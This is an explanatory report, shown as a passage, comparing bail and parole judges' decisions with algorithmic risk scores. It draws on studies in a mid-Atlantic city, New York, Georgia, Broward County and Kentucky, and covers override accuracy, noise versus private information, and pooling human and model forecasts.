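In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail more often than the judge ordered it, so comparing them mixed accuracy with severity. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates the two by comparing each of 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with how a risk score would have performed if it had released the same number of people. The paper finds that the judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the score, and about 10 percent did better. The article appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main results, but the detailed figures come from the 2023 working paper.

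### The court and its matrix

The city was one of the first places in the United States to use a risk assessment at bail hearings, and its judges had received scores since the mid-2000s. The version in use from October 2016 to March 2020 gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A 6 for new arrest led to a recommendation to detain, and any other combination led to a recommendation to release, sometimes with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

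Judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The report listed the facts used to calculate the score and several that the score ignored, such as race, gender, address, the details of the charge and any warning from a pretrial officer that the defendant might threaten a witness. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes, almost always without a prosecutor present. Demeanour and argument therefore mattered less than in Dane County, and researchers could read most of what the judge had read.

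| 37,855 cases | Released (*D* = 0) | Detained (*D* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Release recommended (*A* = 0)** | 28,208 (74.5%) | 3,784 (10.0%) |
| **Detention recommended (*A* = 1)** | 3,142 (8.3%) | 2,721 (7.2%) |

The tool recommended release for 84.5 percent of defendants. Judges overrode 12 percent of those recommendations and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. The harsh and lenient overrides nearly cancelled out, leaving 83 percent of defendants released, whereas in Dane County most overrides were lenient. Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. The rate was about 14 percent among defendants released on the tool's recommendation and 29 percent among those released against it.

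The columns record whether the defendant was released, which is not always what the judge intended. Defendants given money bail count as released if they paid it and as detained if they could not. In 82 percent of the lenient overrides, the defendant got out by paying. Some judges may have set bail expecting the defendant to stay in jail, in which case the matrix counts the decision as lenient only because the defendant could pay.

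### Holding the release rate fixed

An override tests a judge's skill at prediction only if the judge disagrees with the score about which defendants are riskier, not just about how much risk is acceptable. Angelova and colleagues isolate this skill by setting the score's cutoff to match each judge's release rate. They compare a judge who releases 80 percent of defendants with a rule that releases the 80 percent with the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the score does but prefers a different cutoff will do exactly as well as the score on this test.

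Angelova and colleagues code release as 1, the reverse of the agreement matrix. With release as *D* = 0, and *Y*(0) equal to 1 if a person would commit misconduct once released, their measure for each judge is

Δ = *E*[*Y*(0) | *D* = 0] − *E*[*Y*(0) | score ≤ *s*]

where *s* is the cutoff at which the score would release as many people as the judge. If Δ is positive, the judge's overrides have made the decisions less accurate.

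Suppose that 15 of 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released, and that a judge releases 80 people.

| | Judge | Score with the cutoff moved |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 80 | 80 |
| Released and commit misconduct (false negatives) | 12 | 10 |
| Detained | 20 | 20 |
| Detained but harmless (false positives) | 17 | 15 |

The judge makes two more errors of each kind than the score does. When the judge and the score release the same share of people, these two differences are always equal, because each extra risky person released means one more harmless person detained. This judge is therefore worse than the score for any value of *c*, the weight on a false positive. In Dane County the comparison depended on *c* because the judge and the recommendation differed in severity.

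### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

The first term of Δ is easy to observe, but the second is not, because judges detained some of the people whom the score would have released. Angelova and colleagues estimate the second term by comparing judges. The court ran day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so people arrested at about the same time were assigned to judges almost at random. The judges therefore saw similar mixes of people, but they released different shares of them.

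Take three judges who see comparable groups of low-scoring defendants:

| | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 80% | 12.0% |
| Second judge | 90% | 13.0% |
| Third judge | 95% | 13.5% |
| *Line extended to full release* | *100%* | *14.0%* |

Among released people, the misconduct rate rises by one point for every ten-point increase in the release rate. A straight line through the three judges' rates gives an estimate of 14 percent for the whole group if everyone were released. The first judge released 80 of every 100 people, and 9.6 of those 80 committed misconduct. If 14 of the full 100 would have done so, then 4.4 of the 20 detained would have, or 22 percent. Assuming that detained people resemble released people with the same score would have given only 12 percent. The method can therefore detect private information that the simpler comparison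 would miss.

Angelova and colleagues repeated this at nine cutoffs and joined the results with straight lines to estimate the score's performance at any release rate between about 70 and 100 percent. Five of the nine cutoffs are enough to show the pattern.

| Share of defendants the score would release | Estimated misconduct among them |
|---|---|
| 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 79.9% | 13.0% |
| 84.5% (the official cutoff) | 13.8% |
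| 92.1% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 14.7% |

The lines did not have to extend far for low scorers, because for most of the lower cutoffs at least one judge had released everyone.

### How the judges compared

Individual judges released from just over 70 percent to more than 95 percent of defendants. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher (standard error 0.5) than it would have been if the score had chosen whom to release at each judge's own release rate. The difference is about 15 percent of the average misconduct rate of 15.9 percent. Angelova and colleagues estimate that using the score this way would prevent about 300 incidents a year.

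By a rough calculation from the matrix, releasing everyone the tool recommended for release would have freed slightly more people than the judges did. To overturn this result, misconduct in that group would have to reach the judges' 15.9 percent. That would require about 27 percent of the people in the harsh-override cell to commit misconduct, nearly twice the rate among low scorers who were released. Ho's figures for Virginia show a similar ratio, so this is conceivable. The evidence against it comes from the comparison across judges, which puts the misconduct rate for all low scorers at 13.8 percent, with an approximate 95 percent interval that ends at 15.4.

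In the raw estimates, 76 percent of judges did worse than the score. Some of the others had few cases and probably did better by luck, and correcting for this raises the figure to 90 percent. The standard error is about 6 points, so the share of judges who improve on the score could be anywhere from near zero to 22 percent. The correction assumes that judges' true differences follow a bell curve, which always puts some judges ahead of the score, but a more flexible method gave 92 percent.

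Differences between judges seem to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges predicted from the earlier half to be one point worse than the score were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 percent of judges would have had less misconduct if they had released the same number of people at random. This is much less certain than the comparison with the score. Random release should produce the misconduct rate of the whole population, which they estimate at 14.7 percent. Since 15.9 percent of released people committed misconduct, that estimate implies that only about 9 percent of detained people would have done so if released. Yet the detained people had about twice as many prior arrests, on average, as those released.

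If detained people would instead have behaved like released people with the same recommendation, the rate for the whole population would be about 16.7 percent, and the average judge would have done better than chance. That figure is at the edge of the estimate's margin of error. The share of judges who do worse than chance also varies widely with the method and the type of case, from 14 percent for felony charges alone to 92 percent when the estimate uses a curve instead of a straight line. The share who do worse than the score stays between 74 and 98 percent throughout.

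Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among those released. The number of incidents would still rise, from about 13 to about 15 per 100 people arrested, because more people would be free to commit them.

### Who the better judges were

To study why judges differed, Angelova and colleagues divided them into 19 "high-skill" and 43 "low-skill" judges, which this report calls stronger and weaker. The stronger group makes up more than 10 percent of judges because it includes every judge with more than a one-in-ten chance of being better than the score, so some of its members are probably worse. On average, the stronger judges had 1.5 points less misconduct than the score, and the weaker ones had 3.5 points more. These averages probably exaggerate the gap, because the study used the same outcomes to sort the judges and to measure them.

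Stronger judges overrode the score about as often as weaker ones. The two groups did not differ clearly in experience, gender, race, party or legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group (standard error 12). That result could be due to chance, given how many traits were tested, but former officers also did worse on the continuous measure, by 2.5 points (standard error 0.7). Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work trains people to decide quickly without considering many alternatives.

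The evidence that more accurate judges are also fairer is thin, although Angelova and colleagues say in their abstract that the best judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Judges with smaller gaps in release rates between white and non-white defendants of equal risk were more likely to be in the stronger group, but this relationship disappears when the analysis uses each judge's actual distance from the score instead of the two groups.

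### Private information or noise

Both groups treated the facts in the score similarly. Their release rates were nearly identical at every score, and fell by similar amounts where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Angelova and colleagues then trained a machine-learning model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts in the score. The model reproduces how a group usually responds to those facts, but leaves out whatever made judges decide differently in a particular case.

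| Misconduct compared with the score (percentage points) | Stronger judges | Weaker judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | −1.5 | +3.5 |
| Part explained by habits the model could imitate | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Part left unexplained | −1.7 | +2.8 |

If both groups of judges had applied their habits consistently, their results would have been similar, and slightly worse than the score's. Departing from those habits improved the stronger judges' results and worsened the weaker judges' results. Both groups responded to something outside the score, and the difference in their results fits the distinction between private information, *U*, and noise, *ε*.

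Weaker and stronger judges differ partly in how they respond to facts in the written report. Defendants with an out-of-state address were 9 percentage points less likely to be released than otherwise similar defendants under weaker judges, but only 3 points less likely under stronger ones. Weaker judges also reacted more to a missing phone number, and less to a charge of violence against an adult or a pretrial officer's warning. Angelova and colleagues say that the address and phone number are weak predictors of misconduct and that the violence charge and the warning do predict it, but they do not report the results behind these claims.

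These facts account for only a small part of the gap. Adding the extra information from the report to the imitation model raised the part the model could explain for weaker judges from 0.7 points to 1.0, out of a total of 3.5. Most of what the stronger judges knew is therefore unidentified, which is odd because judges relied heavily on a document the researchers had. It may lie in details that nobody coded, such as the exact wording of a charge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence on private information suggestive, partly because there were only 62 judges.

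The clearest evidence of noise comes from judges' reactions to an unrelated crime. Occasionally a judge handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as murder or rape, while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge. Over the next four shifts, the judge's release rate for other defendants fell by 5.4 points, then recovered. The drop was 5.6 points for weaker judges and absent for stronger ones, though the difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance. A graph in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), shows the weaker judges' release rate about 12 points down in the second shift.

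This reaction mainly harmed defendants with low risk scores, whom the tool had recommended for release. Non-white defendants' chance of release fell by 10 points, while white defendants' chance barely changed. Misconduct among the people still released did not measurably fall, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Judges might reasonably learn something about risk from one terrible case, but if they had, the reaction should have lasted longer than a few shifts.

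Angelova and colleagues also asked judges how important 19 factors were in deciding whether to require money bail. Of the 28 who answered, 11 were in the stronger group and 17 in the weaker one.

| Gave the factor above-median importance | Stronger judges | Weaker judges |
|---|---|---|
| Financial resources | 73% | 35% |
| Mental health | 64% | 24% |
| Substance abuse | 91% | 59% |
| Gender | 9% | 35% |
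| Race | 0% | 12% |

Angelova and colleagues emphasise that weaker judges gave more weight to race, but 12 percent of 17 judges is two people. The difference on money and health is larger and involves more judges. Even so, the reasons judges report may differ from their actual reasons, and few would readily admit to considering race.

A decision that a model cannot explain may still be a careful one. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 21 magistrates who set bail for more serious misdemeanours in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They fitted many small decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions, to each magistrate's rulings. Depending on the magistrate, between 2 and 33 percent of rulings contradicted every tree that fitted well. The researchers read the records for a sample of these rulings and traced each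 one in the sample to data errors, charges outside the county or case details missing from the dataset.

A ruling that looks random in the data can therefore still rest on a real fact. But Manchanda and colleagues also found that a single magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases about 76 percent of the time, while different magistrates did so only about 55 percent of the time. Two magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Private information about individual defendants is unlikely to explain such a consistent split. The researchers had no data on what defendants did afterwards, so they could not test whether the magistrates' extra facts led to better decisions.

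### Better prediction or better supervision?

Stronger judges in the mid-Atlantic city also attached different conditions to release. For defendants with the same risk score, they were 10 percentage points less likely than other judges to require money bail, 13 points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions such as treatment. Angelova and colleagues interpret this mainly as a difference in how judges use information. A judge who sets money bail has to guess what the defendant can afford, and a wrong guess may release a high-risk defendant who has savings or jail a low-risk defendant who doesn't.

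Another explanation is that treatment and supervision made people behave better. The method assumes that a person's misconduct after release would be the same whichever judge released them. If release conditions change behaviour, the people a judge releases could commit less misconduct than those released by following the score, even if the judge is no better at spotting risk. That would still be a good reason to keep the judge's discretion, but a court could perhaps get the same benefit by following the score and giving everyone the better conditions.

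*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole officers in Georgia, raises the same problem. Powell works for the state agency that employs the officers. Each parolee had a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined the recommended level of supervision out of three, and an officer could choose a stricter or more lenient level. Unlike detained defendants, everyone in the study was in the community, so researchers could see who reoffended.

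The study covered 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cutoff. Within three years, 62 percent of those whose officers followed the recommendation were arrested again, compared with 55 percent after a harsh override and 63 percent after a lenient one. With various adjustments for background, reoffending was 5 to 8 percentage points lower after harsh overrides and not significantly different after lenient ones.

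Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers' judgment adds something to the algorithm. The people officers chose for closer supervision reoffended less than others with similar scores, which counts against the officers' judgment as a prediction of risk. The result supports the officers only if the supervision itself reduced reoffending. If the people they chose would otherwise have reoffended as often as the rest, supervision reduced their reoffending by about 7 points, and by more if they were riskier to begin with. If they were already 7 points less likely to reoffend, supervision had no effect and the officers had misjudged them.

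The last possibility is realistic. People who received harsh overrides had more convictions for violent crimes, which may be why officers worried about them, but they were also slightly older and had fewer arrests for drug and property crimes. According to Assamidanov and Powell, the state assigned officers at random, but the officers' overrides were not random. A stronger test would compare all the parolees of officers who often override with all the parolees of officers who rarely do.

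Other evidence on supervision is mixed. In a study of Georgia's parole board, Godfrey, Tan and Zapryanova (2024) suggest that closer supervision, together with more lenient parole decisions, could explain falls in reoffending there. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) found in *Risk Assessment Overrides* that officers' overrides in the US federal system did not improve prediction.

### Other aims, and what carries over to sentencing

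This assessment of the bail judges assumes that they were trying to follow the law. The law in this city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and their instructions ruled out other aims, such as punishing someone for refusing to admit guilt. Judges might still have cared more about violence than about missed hearings, or quietly been lenient with young defendants.

Angelova and colleagues tested some of these possibilities. When they counted only new violent crime, 94 percent of judges did worse than the score, and when they weighted each incident by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent did. They also compared judges with the score within groups of defendants, because a judge who releases risky teenagers out of mercy might look unskilled overall but should still be able to tell which teenagers are riskier. Among people aged 25 or younger, 84 percent of judges still did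 worse than the score, and among older people 90 percent did. These checks cannot rule out aims that vary within a group, such as sympathy for a defendant who cares for a sick parent.

Angelova and colleagues note that their method is hard to apply at sentencing because such aims are often lawful there. Researchers could still compare a judge's decisions with those based on a risk score, keeping the number of people spared prison the same. But Δ would count any extra reoffending that results from a judge's mercy as a lack of skill. Comparing only offenders of similar age would reduce this problem when judges are lenient because of youth, but not when they are lenient because of remorse, which court data rarely record.

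Missing outcomes would also be a bigger problem in Virginia. The bail judges released 88 percent of low scorers, so estimating what would happen if they released everyone required only a short extension of the line. Virginia's judges give an alternative sentence to only about half of low scorers, so the line would probably have to extend much further, and small errors in its slope would matter more. Prosecutors also influence sentences through plea agreements, which would make it even harder to attribute the result to the judge.

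The finding about judges' reactions to an unrelated violent crime is easier to apply to sentencing, because no accepted aim of punishment justifies giving one person a longer sentence for what another did. Angelova and colleagues did not study sentencing, so it is unknown whether judges react the same way there. Researchers could test this using the dates and sentences in ordinary court records, without needing to know who would have reoffended.

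## New York and Florida: replacing the judge or pooling the two predictions

If most bail judges would do better by following a risk score, a court could let the score decide. In the best-known argument for this, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) ran a simulation with bail data from New York City and estimated that an algorithm could reduce pretrial misconduct by up to a quarter without jailing more people. A later reanalysis of the same data supports letting the algorithm decide only the cases where judges make demonstrable errors. A court could also combine the judge's prediction with the algorithm's. Researchers tried combining forecasts of reoffending in Broward County, Florida, and the result was barely more accurate than either forecast alone.

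### The New York simulation

New York City police made about 1.46 million arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. About 758,000 of these cases led to a decision on release before trial, according to *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024). Kleinberg and colleagues used the data to train gradient boosted trees, a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

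Their main outcome, which they call "crime", was missing a court date. Using missed court dates fits New York law, which lets judges set bail to secure a person's return to court but not because the person seems dangerous (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025, *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*).

Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges to fill in missing outcomes. The judges received similar cases because assignment was close to random, as in the mid-Atlantic city. Suppose a lenient and a strict group of judges each see 100 similar people.

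| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 90 | 16 |
| Strict judges | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judges' releases, minus the ten people the algorithm rates riskiest | 80 | 10 |

The strict judges jail ten more people than the lenient ones and prevent two missed court dates. The algorithm also jails ten more people than the lenient judges, but it prevents six missed court dates. The lenient judges released all ten of the people the algorithm would jail, so we know how they behaved.

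This comparison can only test the effect of making lenient judges stricter. An algorithm that ran the whole system would also release some people whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, and nobody observed how those people would have behaved if released. For them, Kleinberg and colleagues tried several assumptions about how much risk was missing from the recorded facts.

They found that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent at the same jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent at the same crime rate. A city could also choose a smaller reduction in both. In Rambachan and Ludwig's sample of the data, judges released 72 percent of defendants, and 15 percent of those released missed court. For every 1,000 defendants, that means 280 in jail and about 109 who missed court. In the simulation, the algorithm could lead to up to about 27 fewer people missing court,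 or about 117 fewer in jail.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the algorithm could achieve this while reducing racial disparities, and that the gains remained when Kleinberg and colleagues allowed for judges who favoured people with jobs or spouses. The algorithm probably did not need to be very accurate. A similar model that Rambachan and Ludwig trained on the same data had an AUC of 0.69, which is ordinary for a bail instrument. Much of the simulated gain must therefore come from weaknesses in the judges' decisions.

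### Why high-risk people went home

Judges released defendants less often as predicted risk rose, but the decline levelled off among the riskiest defendants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, judges released people with a 75 percent predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48 percent risk.

Most of the high-scoring people whom judges released did fail after release, even if they had something reassuring about them that the data left out. The algorithm was trained on people whom judges had released, and its predictions were well calibrated, so the 75 percent already reflects any such facts.

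Kleinberg and colleagues traced many of the errors to the current charge. Judges tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. For example, a judge might release a shoplifting suspect with a long history of skipping court, and jail a first-time defendant who is accused of a felony but would have attended every hearing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested that judges overweight the charge because it is the most vivid fact in front of them.

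Strict judges did not correct this, because the extra people they jailed came from all levels of predicted risk. If they had ranked defendants as the algorithm did and set a lower cutoff, those extra people would have been the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges released.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what judges would decide, without using data on who later missed court. Following the model's predictions led to less crime than the judges' own decisions. Like the imitation models in the mid-Atlantic study, this one kept the judges' usual responses and dropped their departures from them. If the departures had mostly reflected private information, removing them would have made the decisions worse. The decisions improved, so the departures must have contained more noise than insight. Because the model averages over many judges, its decisions also don't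 depend on which judge a defendant happens to get.

The model that imitated the judges presumably still gave too much weight to the current charge, because it copied their habits. An algorithm trained on outcomes can correct both the habits and the noise.

### What counts as a systematic mistake

Another possible defence of the judges is that they know the shoplifter will probably miss court but think weeks in jail are too harsh for shoplifting. Their decision would then reflect an omitted payoff rather than a bad forecast. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, reanalysed the New York data with a test designed to distinguish the two.

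A judge makes a systematic prediction mistake, in this test, if no accurate forecaster could have made the same decisions, whatever private information the forecaster had and however he or she weighed the two kinds of error. To see how anyone could establish this, let *p* be the chance that a person misses court if released, and let *c* again be the weight on a needless detention, with a weight of 1 on a missed court date. Releasing the person has an expected cost of *p*, and detaining the person has an expected cost of *c*(1 − *p*). An accurate judge therefore releases people when

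*p* ≤ *c* / (1 + *c*)

and detains them when *p* is higher. Everyone released is then below the cutoff and everyone detained is above it. The same must be true of averages, so no group of released people can have a higher rate of missed court dates than any group of detained people, provided that the judge applies the same *c* to both.

Suppose a judge sees two groups of 100 people, all of the same race and age bracket.

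| | Low predicted risk | High predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 80 | 50 |
| Missed court after release | 5 (6%) | 20 (40%) |
| Detained | 20 | 50 |
| Most who could have missed court if released | 6 (30%) | 50 (100%) |

The 6 in the bottom row is an upper limit calculated from other judges' decisions. Suppose the most lenient judges released 95 of 100 similar low-risk people, and 6 of those 95 missed court. Even if the other 5 would all have missed court, the total for the group could not exceed 11. Five of the people this judge released missed court, so at most 6 of the 20 detained would have done so.

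The judge accepted a risk of at least 40 percent by releasing high-risk people who missed court 40 percent of the time, but detained low-risk people whose rate was at most 30 percent. No value of *c* justifies both choices. The judge's private information can't justify them either, because it could only change who was released within each group, and the averages already include its effects.

The test works only if there is a limit on what judges may care about. If *c* could vary with every fact about a defendant, it could justify any decision. Rambachan therefore lets *c* depend on a few characteristics, such as race and age, and assumes that everything else matters only as a clue to risk. This assumption can fail even when a judge forecasts risk correctly. For example, single parents may be more likely to miss a hearing because of childcare, but jailing them may also do more harm because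 of their children. A judge who releases them for that reason might fail the test.

Rambachan and Ludwig report results for the 25 judges with the most cases, who decided about 243,000 of them.

| What a judge's view of the costs may depend on | Judges who failed the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

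These figures correct for the likelihood that some of the 25 judges would fail the test by chance. Without the correction, about half failed. The last row partly addresses the shoplifting defence. Allowing judges to treat felonies and misdemeanours differently does not make their decisions look more consistent, though a judge could still have drawn finer distinctions, such as between shoplifting and a minor assault.

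The estimate that 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes is a minimum, because a judge whose errors are small, or whose detained defendants have very uncertain outcomes, will pass the test. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64 percent failed, but predicting new arrests was not part of a judge's job under New York law.

### Replacing some decisions or all of them

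The judges who failed the test treated low-risk and high-risk people as more alike than they were. Each judge's clearest error concerned people in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and most of these errors concerned Black defendants. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the middle three-fifths, no judge failed.

This suggests letting an algorithm decide the cases at both extremes and leaving the rest to the judge. Rambachan compared this with replacing the judge entirely. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, letting the algorithm decide only where systematic mistakes occur does at least as well as the judges, however one weighs the two kinds of error. Whether replacing every decision is better depends on those weights. Rambachan and Ludwig found that, even among judges who had failed the test, full replacement brought no improvement or made things worse when the weight on needless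 detention fell in a broad middle range (0.3 to 0.8 on their scale).

This is likely because the algorithm adds little in the middle of the risk range, where people's recorded facts point to similar risks and a judge's private information may be more useful. The method is also cautious, because it compares the worst plausible result under the algorithm with the worst plausible result under the judge. The algorithm's worst case is bad when it would release many people whose behaviour after release nobody has observed. Replacing the judge entirely might therefore work better than this analysis can show.

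Partial replacement would still be a large change because the two extremes contain roughly two-fifths of all cases. A court would also need a lot of data to know whose decisions to replace, since each of the 25 judges had heard at least 5,000 cases. Rambachan and Ludwig treat replacement as a thought experiment. They expect judges to keep the final decision, and use the results to show where advice would be most useful.

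### New York after the simulation

In late 2019, New York City introduced a new risk score as advice, leaving these decisions to judges. The Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice's *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* describes how two research firms developed the score from the records of more than 1.6 million arrests. The city's old instrument had asked whether the defendant expected someone to come to the arraignment, but the answer turned out to predict nothing.

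The state changed its bail law at about the same time, so the simulation's figures apply to a system that no longer exists. Judges' habits seem similar, though. Goh and colleagues studied about 252,000 decisions from 2021 to 2023. The new score led to a recommendation of release without conditions for 88 percent of people.

| Charge | Recommended for release without conditions | Judge followed that recommendation |
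|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% |

Judges set bail or ordered detention for 41 percent of people who were charged with violent felonies and recommended for release. Nearly all the others were released, either unconditionally or under supervision in the community.

Judges again seem to be responding to the charge, although Goh and colleagues found that a violent felony charge does not predict missing court. They also found that judges followed the recommendation less often for people with past convictions, earlier warrants or no current address. The score already takes criminal history and housing into account, so these judges may be counting the same facts twice.

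In violent felony cases with a recommendation of release, judges followed it less often for Black defendants (26 percent) than for white defendants (43 percent). Adjusting for differences in criminal history, housing and other factors reduced the gap from 17 percentage points to 9.

Of the released people whom the tool had recommended for release, 90 percent attended every court date. That supports the recommendations, but it is not direct evidence about the people whom judges kept in jail. Goh and colleagues also could not tell whether judges had looked at the score. State law also requires judges to consider certain factors, including whether the alleged crime caused serious harm, even if those factors do not predict attendance.

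### Pooling two forecasts in Florida

Replacing the human with a model discards whatever the human knows. Pooling instead combines both forecasts by formula, in the hope that their errors will partly cancel out. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, tried pooling with COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and 1,000 defendants from Broward County.

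The human forecasts came from an earlier experiment by Dressel and Farid, who paid ordinary people online to read a short description of each defendant and predict whether he or she would reoffend within two years. Twenty people judged each defendant. Their majority prediction was right about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for COMPAS, a result that led many people to question the value of risk scores.

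Two predictors can be equally accurate but make different errors. Tan and colleagues averaged the 20 answers into a human risk score and compared it with COMPAS case by case.

| | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.0% |
| Only COMPAS right | 16.2% |
| Only the human score right | 15.9% |
| Both wrong | 18.9% |

The two scores disagreed about nearly a third of defendants. Someone who always knew which score to believe would be right in 81 percent of cases, far more often than either score alone. Each score alone had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.72, and always choosing the right one would raise it to 0.85. The best real combination, a weighted average of the two scores, reached only 0.74, a gain within the margin of error.

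### When disagreement is useful

A simplified version of these results, with 100 defendants, shows why. The two forecasts agree on 68 defendants and are right about 49 of them. They disagree on the other 32, and each is right about 16 of them. Suppose also that half of those 32 defendants are young.

| Disputed cases where the model is right | Young (16 people) | Older (16 people) | Best possible total of correct forecasts |
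|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement without a pattern | 8 | 8 | 49 + 8 + 8 = 65 |
| Disagreement with a pattern | 13 | 3 | 49 + 13 + 13 = 75 |

In the first row, knowing a defendant's age does not help anyone choose between the forecasts. Following the model, following the people or tossing a coin to choose between them gets 65 right. In the second row, a court could follow the model for young defendants and the people for older ones, and get 75 right. Both rows have the same number of disagreements and the same overall accuracy for each forecaster, so counting disagreements cannot show whether combining two forecasts will help. Combining them helps only if something known at the time of the decision helps indicate which one is right.

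If a court picks the right forecast in a share *q* of the disputed cases, it gets 49 + 32*q* cases right. Picking correctly 60 percent of the time adds only about 3 to the 65 it would get right by picking at random.

Broward County's results were close to the first row of the table. Among the disputed defendants, Tan and colleagues' best combined model had an AUC of 0.60, against 0.55 for choosing between the two scores at random, with a margin of error of 0.07. The defendants for whom COMPAS was correct were much like those for whom the human readers were correct. Both forecasts relied mainly on age and the number of prior offences, so defendants with similar ages and records were hard to tell apart with either score.

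This is weak evidence against pooling a model with a judge, because the readers saw only a few recorded facts and had no private information. A judge might disagree with the model after hearing about a threat to a witness, and that information could help show which of them is right. The sample was also small, with at most 340 disputed cases. Tan and colleagues called for the same analysis with real judges and a record of what else those judges knew.

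### People who receive the advice

In court, the judge sees the score and decides how much weight to give it, rather than averaging the two forecasts by formula. Green and Chen tested a version of this in a 2019 laboratory experiment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than those who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but it affected the two groups differently when the predicted risk was high.

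People may also barely use the advice. In another 2019 experiment, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their answers in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction.

Later work made the human forecasters look weaker than they had in 2018. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and again found that people matched the algorithms. But the algorithms predicted better on three other datasets. Their lead was especially large when participants did not learn after each answer whether they had been right, which is closer to a judge's position. The algorithms also did better when participants received more facts about each person. This matters for pooling because extra facts are supposed to be the human's advantage, and these participants used them less well than the algorithms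 did.

These experiments are six to eight years old, and their participants were not working judges. The August 2026 study by Manchanda and colleagues uses real rulings by Harris County's bail magistrates. A single small decision tree matched between 75 and 100 percent of each magistrate's decisions, after the researchers excluded the rulings that no good tree could explain. This result may be less impressive than it sounds, because magistrates refused release on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, in 82.5 percent of the cases studied. A rule that always predicted refusal would also do well.

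The trees differed so much that a model trained on one magistrate often predicted another's decisions poorly. An imitation of the average magistrate, like the one Kleinberg and colleagues built for New York, would therefore make decisions depend much less on who hears a case. Manchanda and colleagues do not advocate replacing magistrates. Their study had no data on what defendants did afterwards. With such data, researchers could apply each magistrate's own rule to that magistrate's cases and see whether consistency alone improves the results.

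## Kentucky, Pennsylvania and a RAND study: what happens when judges follow the model more or less

Most courts that use a risk score leave the decision to the judge, so the score affects outcomes only to the extent that judges use it. Kentucky got its bail judges to set money bail less often for low-scoring people by attaching a recommendation to scores the judges already had. Pennsylvania gave its sentencing judges a tool they mostly ignored. In Pittsburgh, bail judges who often followed release recommendations released more than three times as many people as judges who rarely did, and the people assigned to the more lenient judges reoffended no more often. If the two groups of judges saw similar defendants, this is good evidence that much of the stricter judges' harshness prevented no crime.

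### Kentucky: a recommendation added to a known score

In Kentucky in 2011, a pretrial officer interviewed each person booked into jail, calculated a risk score and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge then set bail in a few minutes. The score came from 12 yes-or-no questions and ran from 0 to 24. Another pending case counted for 7 points, and each of the other items counted for 1 to 3. The officer told the judge only the risk level, which was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and over).

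On 8 June 2011 a new state law made release without money bail the recommended outcome for everyone at low or moderate risk. The formula stayed the same. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so Kentucky's agreement matrix has a top row (*A* = 0) but no bottom one. To override the recommendation, a judge had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

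The legislature was asking for a big change. About 90 percent of cases fell below the cutoff, but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32 percent. A cutoff score of 4 instead of 14 would have matched the judges' existing habits.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used the new law to separate the effect of a forecast from that of the recommendation that usually comes with it. Across about 131,000 cases, lenient bail became roughly 15 percentage points more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, an increase of about half from the earlier rate of 31 percent.

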